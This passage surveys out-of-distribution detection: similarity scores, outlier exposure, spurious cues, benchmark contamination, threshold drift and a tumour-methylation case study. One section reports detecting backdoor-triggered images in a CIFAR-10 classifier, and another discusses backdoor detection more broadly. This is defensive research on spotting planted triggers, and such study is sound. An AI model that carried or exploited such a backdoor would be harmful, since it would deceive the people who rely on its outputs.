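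The argument against similarity scores in OOD detection is that they measure whether the model processes an input like known examples, while users want to know whether the input belongs to a class the model was taught. The model can process inputs from a new class in the same way as known examples. For instance, a classifier trained on horses but not mules may process a mule much as it does a horse, and a more accurate measure of functional similarity would then make the two appear more alike.

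The cost is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose that a share q of OOD inputs produce features with exactly the same distribution as ID features. Any score computed from those features performs at chance on that share, so even if it separates all the others perfectly,

AUROC ≤ 1 − q/2 and FPR95 ≥ 0.95q.

With q = 20%, AUROC can't exceed 0.90, and FPR95 must be at least 19%. A larger reference set wouldn't change either limit.

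OpenOOD's results for an ImageNet ResNet-50 fit this account. On far-OOD data, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.852 for softmax confidence. On near-OOD data, softmax confidence did better, with 0.760 compared with 0.711 for nearest-neighbour distance. The evidence is only indirect because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many features the new classes share with the old ones.

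Real networks rarely map a new class exactly onto an old one, so the argument proves less than it seems to. Seleznova and colleagues tested a pretrained CIFAR-10 network and found that nearest-neighbour distance separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.960. The pretraining data may have included some of the supposedly new classes, but how much information a network loses is still an empirical question.

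Similarity of processing is also the right thing to measure for some purposes, such as looking for backdoors, where the aim is to find out whether the model reached its answer in the usual way. If a classifier processes a mule as it would a horse and labels it "horse", the label is wrong, but nothing suggests a backdoor. A user who relies on this measure therefore can't treat a normal score as evidence that the label is correct.

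Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on a collection of OOD images from other classes. Compared with ordinary softmax confidence, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883 and far-OOD AUROC from 0.778 to 0.814 in OpenOOD's tests on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger near-OOD gain to the training outliers resembling Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. On ImageNet-200, near-OOD AUROC rose by only 0.015, and far-OOD AUROC fell by 0.011.

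Adjusting the features after training is less promising. It might seem that pulling every input toward the nearest known class would help, because ID inputs should move closer to where they belong. But unfamiliar inputs move closer too. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that, if no scores are tied,

change in AUROC = P(corrected pair) − P(spoiled pair).

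A corrected pair is an ID input and an OOD input that the original score ranks wrongly and the new score ranks correctly. A spoiled pair is the reverse. For example, an ID input scoring 0.60 and an OOD input scoring 0.50 start in the right order. If the adjustment adds 0.05 to the first and 0.20 to the second, both look more normal, but the OOD input now wrongly ranks above the ID input.

In Wang and Xiao's experiments, one such adjustment improved AUROC on held-out data from the source used to develop it, but consistently lowered it on the target benchmarks. They also prove that any adjustment that changes the order of two inputs must lower AUROC for some choice of ID and OOD distributions. An improvement on validation data may therefore not hold on different test data.

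### Spurious cues

A spurious cue, such as water behind a ship, is a feature that accompanies a class in the training data but doesn't define it. Zhang and colleagues, citing Ming and colleagues (2022), explain that models that rely on such cues can respond strongly to OOD images that contain them. Such a model might therefore mistake an oil platform at sea for a ship.

A small model shows how similarity measures can inherit the shortcut. Let s describe the object's shape and b its background, and let the output be

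f(x) = w_s s + w_b b.

Every ship in the training data has s = b = 1, and every truck has s = b = −1. The data therefore determine only the sum of the two weights. Suppose training happens to give w_s = 0.2 and w_b = 1, and take the two terms of the output as the features. A ship then has the features (0.2, 1), while an oil platform with s = 0 and b = 1 has (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0.98, so a detector that compares features would barely distinguish the two. Adding more ships to the reference set wouldn't help, because the platform would still be close to them.

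Gradients and weight perturbations can do better in this model. The gradients with respect to the weights are (1, 1) for the ship and (0, 1) for the platform, so their cosine similarity is 0.71. For weight perturbations with five training examples, squared-error loss, β = 1 and γ = 0.1, the first-order formula gives a correlation of only about 0.10 between the ship's loss and the platform's, because the training data do not constrain the difference between w_s and w_b.

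This works because the weight for shape can still be perturbed, but a deep network may have no comparable direction near its trained weights. This may be partly why the local ensembles of Madras and colleagues gave weak results for classifiers trained on celebrity faces that relied on cues such as glasses.

More varied training images may weaken the shortcut itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why data augmentation often improves OOD detection, but they didn't measure how much their networks relied on spurious cues. The benefit also depends on the augmentation method. On ImageNet without shifted ID images, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of a detector called ASH from 0.782 to 0.822, while StyleAugment left it almost unchanged.

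### Test and training sets that contain known classes

Some errors come from the benchmark itself. OpenOOD removed about 12% of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images because they overlapped with in-distribution classes. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO by hand-selecting 5,879 images that are OOD for ImageNet.

If a share c of the supposed OOD images really show known classes and score like other ID images, the measured AUROC is

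(1 − c) × true AUROC + c/2.

With c = 12%, a perfect detector would score 0.94, and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.85. A detector that responded only to the difference in style between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR could score 1.00, since it would flag the mislabelled images too. Contamination can therefore favour the detectors most likely to raise false alarms under covariate shift.

Processing artefacts can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues exclude resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a dataset of scenes, because visible artefacts make these images trivial to detect. They reviewed more than 100 papers and found several that still used such data.

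Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that images collected from the internet for outlier exposure are also often contaminated with known classes. A classifier trained to treat every image in such a collection as OOD may learn to recognise the collection's style instead of unfamiliar content.

Earlier methods grouped the images into clusters and treated each one as either known or unknown. Peng and colleagues sort them by energy score instead and allow a third outcome:

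1. Calculate −energy for the labelled ID images, and choose an upper and a lower quantile of these scores as thresholds.
2. Treat an unlabelled image as ID if its score is above the upper threshold, and give it the predicted label.
3. Treat it as OOD if its score is below the lower threshold.
4. Leave it out of training if its score falls between them.

They report better results than earlier methods on two benchmarks with mixed training data. But the classifier sorts its own training data, so it can reinforce its own mistakes. For example, if a mule gets a high score, the classifier trains on it as a horse, which would make later mules harder to detect.

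### Thresholds that go out of date

Even if a score still ranks inputs well, its threshold can become unsuitable. Suppose that the scores of ID inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags the lowest share α. If the mean later falls by d standard deviations, the false-alarm rate becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + d),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For α = 5%, the threshold starts 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. After a fall of one standard deviation it is only 0.645 below the new mean, and the detector flags 26% of ID inputs.

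| Fall in the mean score | False alarms, 5% threshold | False alarms, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 13% | 3% |
| 1 standard deviation | 26% | 9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 64% | 37% |

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms after the drift, but its false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor. Drift matters even more when anomalies are rare. In the earlier base-rate example, a fall of one standard deviation would increase false alarms from 495 to about 2,570, and only 3% of all alarms would be real.

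A sudden rise in the alarm rate is easy to notice but hard to interpret. A rise from 5% to 26% could come from drift, or it could mean that 23% of inputs have become anomalous and the detector is catching 95% of them. Someone has to examine a sample of the flagged inputs to find out which explanation is right.

Recalibrating on recent normal inputs restores the false-alarm rate but not the gap between normal and anomalous scores. Suppose anomalous scores have the same spread as normal scores and originally average three standard deviations lower. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 91% of anomalies. If normal scores fall by one standard deviation and anomalous scores don't change, recalibration brings false alarms back to 5%, but the detector then catches only 64% of anomalies.

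Replacing old reference examples with recent ones may again widen the gap in scores between normal and anomalous inputs, because the score then compares new inputs with examples collected under the same conditions. Someone must first check that the new examples are normal, or anomalies could enter the reference set.

### Noise in the reference images

The reference examples can also differ from the inputs because they are of poor quality. Keenan and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every trusted image while leaving the test images unchanged. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor whose trigger is an image blended into the input. The table gives AUROCs for detecting triggered images.

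| Standard deviation of the noise | Mean correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 0.01 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| 0.025 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

With noise of 0.05, best-class correlation fell from the most accurate version to the least accurate, while the accuracy of mean correlation hardly changed. Keenan and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that taking the largest class average lets a single distorted class determine the score. If noise raised a triggered image's correlation with one of ten classes from 0.1 to 0.6, the largest average could rise to 0.6, but the overall mean would rise by only 0.05.

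This can't be the full explanation, because best-class concordance also uses the largest class average and fell only to 0.933. Concordance depends on the size and spread of the loss traces, which may have helped it separate triggered images from noisy trusted ones.

The test covers one classifier and one attack, so it doesn't establish a safe noise level for other systems. It does show that the version that performs best with clean reference images can be a poor choice when they are noisy. A user could check for this without examples of anomalies by adding mild noise to the reference images and measuring how much the scores of normal inputs change.

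### A case from tumour diagnosis

DNA methylation is a chemical modification of DNA whose pattern differs between tumour types. Hospitals use classifiers trained on these patterns to help with diagnosis, but a patient may have a tumour type missing from the training data. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (Alom, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparing features could identify such cases.

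They trained one classifier on 65 classes of sarcoma, which are tumours of bone and soft tissue, and another on 91 classes of brain tumour. They used each dataset as OOD data for the other classifier. Their preferred detector represents each class by the direction that best fits its feature vectors, and flags a sample if its features don't line up with any of these directions.

| Detector, with sarcomas as ID data | AUROC |
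|---|---|
| One direction per class | 0.975 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.974 |
| Reconstruction by ridge regression | 0.931 |
| Squared distance to the overall mean | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 |

The first two results are practically equal. The Mahalanobis distance may have done badly because it needs a covariance matrix for 500 features, estimated from only 832 training samples. With brain tumours as ID data, the preferred detector had an AUROC of 0.957.

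These results may partly reflect how the laboratories measured the samples. The sarcoma data came from a newer type of methylation array than the brain tumour data, so a detector could separate the two by responding to the equipment. Six tumour classes appear in both datasets, and 98 of the brain tumour samples belong to classes that the sarcoma classifier knows. If the detector flagged many of these samples, that would suggest it was responding to the array as well as to the tumour. Alom and colleagues excluded these 98 samples from the main comparison.

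They also tested 33 clinical samples from tumour types outside the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.976. This test is closer to what a hospital needs, since an alarm on any of these samples could have prevented a wrong diagnosis. Most of the samples also came from the same type of array as the sarcoma data. But with only 33 samples, one badly ranked sample could lower the AUROC by up to 0.03.

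The ID samples in this test came from the original reference data, not from the clinical source of the 33 failures, so the result doesn't show how often the detector would flag a routine clinical sample that the classifier gets right. To measure that, a hospital would need to run the detector on its own correctly diagnosed cases.
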